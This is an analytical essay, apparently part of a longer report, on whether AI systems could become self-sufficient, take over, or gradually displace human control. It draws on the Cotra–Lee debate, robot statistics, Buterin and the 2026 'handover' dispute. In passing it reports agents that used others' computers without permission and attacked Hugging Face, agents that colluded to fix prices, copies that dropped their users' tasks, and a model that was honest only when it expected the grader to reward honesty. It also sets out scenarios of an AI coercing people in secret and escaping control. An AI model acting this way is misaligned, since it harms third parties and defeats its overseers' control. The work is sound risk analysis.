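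In theory, copies of an AI system could cooperate by reasoning that they will all make the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A player facing an exact copy might therefore cooperate, expecting the copy to do the same. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game, they did all make the same choice, but they chose betrayal and all scored badly.

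AI agents were better at cooperating when the benefit was obvious. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had an obvious reason to cooperate, since answers found by one could help another.

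In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that good behaviour by individual agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a population of them. They imagine a hundred fishing captains who hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten who carry on come home with all the fish. Next time, more captains may ignore the warning. Law and reputation restrain people in such situations, but AI agents don't yet have much of either. A developer could therefore train its own agents well and still see them lose ground to less scrupulous ones.

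This also bears on how likely AIs are to unite against people. Karnofsky considers the objection that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replies that this would not protect people if the AIs shared an interest in defeating humanity and were willing to work together. The experiments suggest that such an alliance would not be automatic, since even copies of one model fought over a programming language. But Mythos 5 was much better at making peace than the older models, sometimes against its users' wishes. In several runs, the copies held a contest to see whose version of the program ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result and stopped trying to do what their users had asked.

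## Could AI systems keep themselves running without people?

The agents that proved theorems in 2026 relied on people to make their chips, cool their data centers and staff the power stations that supplied their electricity. If all those people had stopped working, the agents would have stopped too, probably within days. Early humans fed themselves and raised their own children, and they didn't need another intelligent species to keep them alive while they learned to farm.

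In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone. She defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She prefers this milestone to "AGI", which she finds too vague to forecast. She considers it plain that today's systems could not keep running without people, whereas people can argue for years about whether a chatbot is generally intelligent.

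### What self-sufficiency would take

AI systems would first have to keep their data centres constantly powered. The equipment that delivers the power wears out, so robots would have to do the work of the electricians, turbine mechanics and roofers who now maintain it. Cotra compares this to how a living body keeps repairing itself.

Making more copies would be harder. For a while, the systems could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their own software more efficient. After that they would need more chips. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns far too small to see. The new chips would need buildings and power stations. The robots doing this work would need factories, and the factories would need motors, bearings and lubricants, each with its own supply chain going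 back to raw materials.

To keep themselves running "indefinitely", in Cotra's word, the systems would also have to keep finding other materials and sources of power as good mines ran out. They would have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She thinks this would take scientific discoveries well beyond anything humans have made. Human civilisation hasn't yet shown that it can meet this demanding standard either.

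Ability alone would not be enough to keep AI systems running without people. An AI that knew how to run a power station could still be in serious trouble if everyone died while people ran all the power stations and there were few robots. Cotra thinks AI would be put to such work soon after it became capable of it. She expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

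An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also stop running, because the power would fail with nobody to fix it. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as something a misaligned AI would need before it wiped out humanity. The argument assumes that the AI is competent and cares what happens afterwards, so it doesn't apply to an AI that misjudged how much it still needed people, or to a person who used AI to make a weapon.

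AI systems' need for human labor also offers little protection against losing control of them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work. They might manipulate or coerce some of those people into building whatever the systems lacked, perhaps in secret.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems would probably carry on for centuries. Later in 2026, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance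 that it never happens.

They disagree much less about software than one might expect from these numbers. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. His doubts are about the physical side, and they come largely from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see delivery robots run by a company called Starship, which were wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects some mixture of repair costs, engineering and thin profits. Similarly, Waymo has working driverless taxis but will need years to put them in most cities.

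Two slow technologies aren't enough to establish a general rule, and Cotra could point to solar panels and batteries, whose output has grown very steadily. She asked Lee whether robots are limited by their hardware or by the AI that controls them. She leans towards the AI, which she thinks was also the limit for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could get much more out of existing robots.

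Lee's first answer is the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot because it is "just physics", whereas picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that can record what a hand feels, so they have no data to train a robot's sense of touch. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could perhaps make up for poor touch much as driverless cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

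The evidence from 2026 partly supports both of them. *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, 2026) describes a training centre in southern China where people wearing headsets steer humanoid robots through jobs such as sorting crates and making coffee. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. Because people control these robots, a lack of intelligence can't be the whole problem, though steering a robot through a headset and handheld controllers may itself be awkward. But the executives and researchers who spoke to Reuters mostly blamed the software. One of them, Tang Wenbin, described much of what people see as "dancing disguised as working".

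Both problems remain at Tesla too. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, still needs work on its AI, mechanical design and reliability. He agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main hardware difficulty, because its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear.

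Lee's second answer is about this kind of wear. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, nobody can afford to use the robot, however clever it is. Musk's list for Optimus included making sure it doesn't wear out after a month. Makers that are further along also treat maintenance as a separate problem. AgiBot, the largest, told Global Times for *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that prototypes, mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

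Cotra has a weaker answer on robots' durability than on their hands. Better software can make up for a clumsy hand and schedule repairs, but it can't stop a gear from wearing. It might design a better gear, though, and part of her forecast rests on AI speeding up engineering in general.

### How many people it would still need

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone that does not require robot bodies, in which an AI population would depend on only a thousand people doing unskilled physical work. Each person would wear a camera and an earpiece, and the AI would tell them what to do, so only the AI would need to understand how a chip factory works.

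Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he didn't accept that a thousand people would be enough, and guessed that the AI would need tens of millions. If a thousand bodies were enough, he pointed out, the AI could use bad robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

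Cotra then explained that she imagined the thousand people working alongside millions of robots and doing what the robots couldn't. Lee still disagreed, because the leftover tasks are in many different places. People have to climb telephone poles and wriggle through crawl spaces to connect cables. If a mine in Chile supplies a material and its machines occasionally need a person, that person has to be in Chile.

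If a million separate workplaces each needed one full-time worker, and machines took over 99 per cent of the work at every one, the remaining work would add up to only 10,000 full-time jobs. But if each site still needed somebody close at hand, a million people would have to be there. Some could travel between sites, and an AI that planned for the problem could move its industry closer together, so Lee's argument doesn't establish a minimum number of people. It does explain why the number needed could fall much more slowly than the amount of work they do.

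Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. When pressed, Lee said he didn't know whether the figure was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Nobody has counted, and Cotra would like someone to go through the whole chain of production, from power stations to the Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC, and record which tasks people do and which machines do. She thinks the number matters for safety because an AI that needs a million people has to keep a society going, whereas one that needs a few hundred might get by with helpers it had threatened or won over.

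### Counting robots

Cotra asked Lee whether, if everyone agreed that robots' bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year, it would be right simply to extend the trend. At that rate, output that starts at 10,000 useful robots this year reaches 10,000 × 2^*n* after *n* years. The right-hand column starts from 50,000, for reasons explained below.

| Years from now | Annual output, starting from 10,000 | Annual output, starting from 50,000 |
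|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 2.6 million | 12.8 million |
| 10 | 10.2 million | 51 million |
| 11 | 20.5 million | 102 million |
| 13 | 82 million | 410 million |
| 14 | 164 million | 819 million |

Starting from 10,000, robot output passes 10 million in about ten years and 100 million in a little over thirteen. At roughly that scale, robots could replace the tens of millions of people in Lee's and Cotra's guesses, and output would reach it decades before Lee's median date.

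Lee doesn't dispute the doubling itself. He agrees that once a good product exists, factories expand and costs fall fairly predictably. But he rejects the assumption that the robots are useful, meaning capable and durable enough to replace people. He doesn't think such robots exist yet, and he thinks it is hard to predict when they will. He said that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and it turned out to be very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

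If production is steady, the number of robots at work is about the number built each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories built ten million robots a year and each lasted ten years, there would eventually be 100 million at work. If each lasted only a week, about 190,000 would be working at any time.

Humanoid robot output has grown quickly. Counterpoint Research reported the 2025 total in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and in August it forecast more than 50,000 for 2026 (Counterpoint Research, 2026). By the end of September it had counted over 38,000 (DIGITIMES, 2026). The research firm IDC found that nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 (Gasgoo, 2026), while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* cites a Chinese industry committee that counted over 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026). If output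 started at 50,000 a year and doubled annually, it would reach 10 million in under eight years and 100 million in eleven.

But most of these machines don't do the kind of work that keeps a power station running. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data in the first half of the year, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics. If those shares hold for the whole year, about 9,000 humanoids will have gone to factories and warehouses in 2026, close to the 10,000 in the first column.

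Humanoid robots that do reach factories can do a single task well. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that separates pieces of cloth with 97 per cent success, for one type of fabric and one kind of product. Another, at an electronics manufacturer, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, about one every 13 seconds. But the general manager of the company behind the cloth robot said that humanoids can't yet run an entire production flow without people.

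Forecasters expect growth to continue, though they disagree about how fast. IDC predicts more than 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030, up from the 510,000 that IDC (2026) predicted in April. Reaching the new figure would mean nearly doubling output every year from 50,000. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia of about 2.6 million a year by 2035, far below the more than 25 million that yearly doubling would give. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed to make a million Optimus robots a year, which is more than IDC's 2030 figure for the whole world. However, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that the company was struggling to make the robots reliably even after raising output about tenfold.

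Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, "even if they're not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong. A rise from 16,000 to over 50,000 in a year seems to fit that description. It has also surprised some professionals. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that the bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China this year from 28,000 to 50,000. But Lee had in mind robots cheap and reliable enough to be worth employing in large numbers, and a robot greeting visitors at a theme park is weak evidence that such robots exist. The share of robots that go into factories, and how long they last there, would be a fairer test than total shipments.

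### Chip factories and the profit motive

Even an AI with plenty of good robots would have to know what to do with them. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but haven't written down and often couldn't fully explain. South American cassava processors and Hadza bow-makers rely on it too, and chip-making may be the most elaborate case.

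Cotra has two replies. Companies might train AI systems on this knowledge while the people who have it are still working, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Alternatively, AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The first is an ordinary business plan, but it would have to succeed for a very large number of jobs. The second depends on how quickly an AI could learn from its mistakes. A chip factory takes weeks or months to process a wafer, so faster thinking would only partly speed up the experiments, unless the AI could simulate the process or test each stage separately.

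They also disagree about whether automating a chip factory would pay. Collier suggested that it would be far more profitable than automating lunch delivery. Lee wasn't sure. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but it would be hugely profitable only if people were limiting production, and he thought that machines already did most of the routine work and that people remained largely because machines break. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and companies trying to build factories in America struggle to find trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but suspected that these companies are short of expertise, which robots with good hands wouldn't provide.

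Cotra seems to have the stronger argument on chips. An AI that had learned what the Taiwanese technicians know could relieve shortages of both expertise and labour, and the demand is enormous. Her case is weaker for everything else. A chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, many of them small and obscure, and Collier asked who would bother to automate those. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Training language models on a very wide range of text automated essay-writing and answering history questions at about the same time, and she expects training on a wide range of physical tasks to do the same for mining, construction and repair.

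Lee thinks the pursuit of profit could lead companies to keep human workers. For most jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do nearly everything if a person brings it the parts. A company that automates 95 or 99 per cent of a job this way may have no reason to spend more on automating the rest. It can expand by adding both machines and people. Output could then soar while every factory still had people working in it, and AI would be no closer to doing without them. Lee therefore watches humanoids in particular, whereas Cotra would count any machine that takes over a step as progress.

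### Shortcuts

Several writers think an AI wouldn't have to wait for companies to build it a complete robot economy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that a superintelligence could keep using human industry until it could do without people. To get there, it could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology.

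There is good evidence that AI systems could take the first steps toward running without people. OpenAI's agents used other companies' computers without permission for days, and commercial laboratories already make DNA to order for customers they never meet. But no AI has built industry that it could run alone. An AI trying to do so would need people to keep working in the meantime, and not to notice or object to what it was doing.

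Byrnes made a more startling proposal in an online discussion. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI is left, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The AI is as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. The robots search houses for more chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. When one robot breaks, the other fixes it. Data centres hold hundreds of millions more chips. Solar panels last about thirty years, and chips can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust, so the growing population of AIs would have a long time to learn how to make new ones.

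An AI wouldn't need to copy today's chip industry either, since that industry developed to make chips cheaply, not to be simple. Byrnes suggests drawing circuits with electron beams, using machines that are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines but extremely slow. An AI with decades to spare might run millions of them in square kilometres of warehouses, which no human business would do.

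Another participant objected that the power grid would collapse within days and generators would fail within weeks or months. Byrnes replied that the AI in his scenario wasn't connected to the grid. He argued that a good electrician could run a chip from a solar panel with car batteries and some wire, so an AI that clever could too. The participant, who had missed that part of the scenario, then accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though "painfully and slowly".

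Parts of this plan have support. Byrnes mentions that crude, fingerless robots built by students for about $20,000 can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. This is some evidence for Cotra's view that brains matter more than bodies. It is hard to reconcile with the one-in-fifty success rate at the Chinese training centre, although recording movements good enough to train a robot may be a higher standard than making coffee. The weakest part of the plan is its reliance on a single chip. Today's leading models run on many chips at once, and only someone who shares Byrnes's unusual views about how little computing power a human-level mind needs would expect one to be enough. If he is right, an AI could become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense with hardly any robots in place, and counting humanoids would give almost no warning of it.

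Cotra suggests a biological alternative, in which a superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines that AI systems might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which would multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Byrnes similarly suggests that robots could grow brain-like computers in vats.

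Bacteria and brains show that self-copying and thinking machinery is physically possible. Lee points out that aeroplanes are better than birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. He thinks that a machine that heals like a finger, or runs all day on the energy in a meal, may need a technology quite unlike steel and plastic. Enough clever AIs would probably develop it eventually, he thinks, but it could take them decades. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on a much faster route. Nobody has built anything close to a self-copying machine that could run an AI, so this disagreement is about how quickly minds far better than ours could do laboratory science, and there is no direct evidence on that.

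### When people would only get in the way

Self-sufficiency is a low standard in one respect, because machines that barely kept going without people would meet it. Cotra has since defined some later milestones, using three thresholds that apply to any industry.

She calls the first of these *adequacy*, the point at which machines could produce something, however little, with no people at all. Farming hasn't reached it, because the harvest would fall to zero if everyone stopped farming. She guesses that losing the machinery would cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines each depend on the other.

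An industry reaches *parity* when losing its AI would slow it down more than losing all its people, and *supremacy* when its output would rise if the people left. Chess reached supremacy some time ago. A grandmaster paired with a top chess program weakens its play unless they agree with every move.

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chips and chip-making equipment to power plants. She thinks AI research might already have reached adequacy and, if not, expects it to within a couple of years. She expects parity perhaps two years after that and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs would learn physical trades from far less data than today's systems need, so production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Lee's whole argument is that this last step would be slow.

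*AI production supremacy* would be the last stage in the sequence. Cotra argues that because making AI draws on so many trades, machines that gained nothing from human help in any of them would gain nothing from it in almost all physical tasks whose results an outsider could check, such as mining ore or putting a satellite into orbit. People who tried to help would do more harm than good. She expects that every country would by then rely entirely on an automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Such reliance would require governments to have kept replacing soldiers with machines until hardly any soldiers were left.

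## Would people stop such systems, or hand them power?

Early humans had no opponent who could understand what they were doing. Even their nearest rivals, other kinds of human such as Neanderthals, had no more idea than anyone else of where things were heading. An advanced AI would start out among governments, armies and companies that already argue about how to limit AI, and among other AI systems that people could use against it. They might stop it, bargain with it or, as Ngo points out, simply give it power.

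### Keeping machines on a short lead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control, partly because AI will spread slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged whole factories around small motors and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI slowly too, especially where a mistake can kill someone.

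Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that however clever a system is, it can do little if people restrict what it can access. Engineers already know how to give a program only the access its task requires, record what it does, and cut it off when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company would want to see an AI perform reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

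The attack on Hugging Face poses a problem for this view, because one of OpenAI's teams knew weeks beforehand that the agents had got onto the internet, and the attack still happened. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI's control was careless and that a company can improve it. But the attack harmed a different company, so OpenAI's commercial reason to fix a faulty product was weaker than they suppose. A trial period in minor matters is also a weak test, because a system could pass every trial by behaving like the late snapshot of o3, which kept its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

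Adoption isn't slow everywhere. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Claude models had written over 90 per cent of its code by September. The companies where a loss of control would matter most are adopting AI fastest. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with members of the team behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded. Both sides agreed that an AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years. The argument from slow adoption therefore applies mostly to the period before such a system exists.

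### Defenders with AI of their own

One branch of *AI 2027* ends in mid-2030, when an AI releases engineered diseases in major cities and kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the attacker almost unlimited technology while leaving everyone else roughly where they are today. He points out that the same scenario implies cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

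He gives rough figures for airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it by half as much again. Multiplied together, that is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, and in a population with no immunity each case infects about 12 to 18 other people. Dividing that number by 18 leaves at most one new infection per case, and an outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one. The three figures are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that no measure makes another less useful, so the result is more an illustration than an estimate. But it shows that several modest defences could combine into a strong one.

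Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use the same bug-finding AI as attackers and fix their code before releasing it. A person facing a superhumanly persuasive machine could have a loyal AI point out the tricks. Even imperfect defences are useful, because an AI that already held a strong position would have a lot to lose if an attack partly failed.

This argument depends on three conditions that he lists. The attacking AI must not already control every local police force and army, must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and must not dominate the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He thinks the first condition might or might not hold, and he calls the argument speculative.

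Critics who debated the post accepted that such defences would make a sudden, clean victory less likely, but they doubted that the defenders would win the war that followed. For example, France might have a power grid that nobody could hack and still face robot armies built by American and Chinese industry. The defenders' AIs might also be misaligned, and could then join the attacker and share the spoils.

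Another participant asked why a misaligned AI would side with other machines rather than people. It could expose the other AIs' plot in return for a reward. Courts and contracts make people's promises believable, whereas AIs planning to break the law would have little reason to trust one another. The critics thought people would probably fail to offer such a reward. Anthropic's experiments with rival copies give some support to both sides, but relying on conflict between AIs looks less safe as newer models get better at resolving it.

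Buterin's argument is strongest when no AI is far ahead of the rest. Accordingly, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) opposes a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. Alexander worries that reckless companies will otherwise get there first. Buterin thinks a large lead would leave everyone else unable to defend themselves, though he claims only "medium confidence" in this.

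### Rivals that left each other alone

Some sceptics think the talk of war is misplaced, because powerful rivals with conflicting aims often end up coexisting. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. The usual explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. People could probably wipe out jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else, and they hardly think about plankton. Rival firms, and even rival gangs, often look for new markets instead of trying to destroy each other, since even a weak opponent can do serious damage in a fight. These sceptics argue that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people but also easier to avoid them or trade with them, so it wouldn't make destruction more likely.

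The weak point is the choice of cases, because most species that people leave alone don't compete with them for anything. Machines that needed a lot of land and electricity would compete with people, as farmers did with wolves.

Mutual benefit also ends when one side stops being useful. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors did the work more cheaply, not because farmers disliked horses. Some of the sceptics would accept the domestication of humans because cats have done well out of it, which is a low standard for a good outcome. A cat may be comfortable, but it has no say in where its owners move, and people in that position would be disempowered even if they were all happy.

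### Giving power away a little at a time

Horses were displaced without anyone having to defeat them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence in a similar way, without any AI breaking away from its owners or planning to take over.

People have some deliberate ways to steer large institutions, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have a less obvious influence that matters at least as much, because institutions have never been able to run without them. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whoever is in charge. If machines can do the work, the government no longer has this reason to look after people.

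In an imaginary country, an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The service is quicker and cheaper, and nobody has done anything sinister. Other industries follow. The table gives invented figures for this country before and after the change, with a 30 per cent tax on both wages and profits.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
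| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

The government now has twice as much money and could afford to be generous, but it depends far less on its workers. Before, a general strike would have cost it at least 60 per cent of its revenue, and more when idle factories stopped making profits. Now a strike would directly cost it 10 per cent, and the machines would keep working. The government has also bought AI to process benefits, draft regulations and patrol the border, each time for a sensible reason, so it needs fewer of the clerks and soldiers who might have refused an order.

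Culture also changes. People in this country get much of their news, entertainment and company from AI systems that compete for their attention. Customs that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out, if slowly, because they depended on healthy people to carry them on. Machines can produce and test new ideas much faster than such customs die out, and they can keep spreading an idea that holds people's attention even if it makes them lonely or passive. When voters decide whether the country relies too heavily on AI, they form their opinions partly by talking to it, and the richest companies pay for the campaign against new limits.

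Even if people voted to limit such systems, returning the work to humans would be hard. An insurer that brought back human staff would lose customers to foreign competitors, and it would struggle to hire because few people under forty would know how to settle a claim. A country that gave up its automated army would be weaker than its neighbours. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks organisations face the same pressure and, whatever their original goal, end up speeding the machines' arrival and "giving more of oneself to it".

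There are good reasons to doubt that it would go this far. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to oil states, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because their money comes from oil. Yet Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve as soldiers, but in many countries governments take great care not to upset them. Neither case is an exact parallel, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, and most workers expect to retire one day. But both suggest that established rights can outlast the usefulness that helped to win them.

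A more troublesome objection is that people would have AI to advise them. If the systems really served their users, anyone could ask whether they would regret the next step. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that seeing a problem coming is not enough when anyone who stops alone loses out to those who continue, as with the fishing captains in Bariach and Law's example. Governments do sometimes solve such problems, though. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did. A similar agreement on AI would be easiest while governments still needed their voters.

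The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that displacement has been slower than people who believe in that consensus expected. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and far less human influence than there is. This is reasonable evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because the figures in the table change most when AI can do nearly everything, and until then displaced workers can often find other work. Ball himself said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

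### The dispute of November 2026

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) takes its title from a belief that Ball finds throughout the AI industry, that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. He detests the idea, and says that most people who hold it see the change as inevitable rather than good. Ball first gave the piece as a lecture and published it as an essay on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

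In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco who regarded "handover", in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI, as one of the better outcomes available. One of them, who was building AI at a large company, told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She later estimated, from her own impression rather than a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety support handover.

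The argument became a public quarrel on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and that rival executives were objecting. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither had named Anthropic. Unnamed critics claimed that Anthropic's view would lead to forfeiting free will, and the headline repeated their claim.

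Mills's evidence about Anthropic came from people familiar with internal discussions, an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and public remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and had imagined a future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

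Amodei answered the same day that he did not want anyone to surrender free will and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He treated particular tasks differently, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. In many of these cases, he thought more freedom for AI was clearly desirable and would save lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

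The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction he drew, since a self-driving car doesn't govern anyone. The economy he imagined fits it badly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it as one of several possibilities. Mowshowitz thinks the reply is consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by others who run Anthropic. The two may be partly talking about different things, since Amodei could reject handover even if many of his colleagues accept it.

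On 30 November both companies announced something more concrete. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.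 These delays are small, but they show a company holding back when it could have gone ahead.

The heads of both companies reject government by AI, but both are still building systems to take over more of people's work. Gradual disempowerment would erode the line Amodei draws between governing and doing tasks. The imagined government that automated its benefits office, its regulations and its border handed over only tasks, but governing consists largely of such tasks. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover he knows of is unstable or worse. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz discusses, hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others. Barak's plan would require a cap on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one.

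### Changing the world without wanting anything

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. They reject the idea of AI as a rival mind. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model does something similar with an enormous quantity of text. Markets have changed human life about as much as any invention, even though prices have no goals of their own.

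This description fits a chatbot better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had a functional agency that prices and printing presses lack. But Farrell and colleagues are surely right that a technology can transform a society without having aims.

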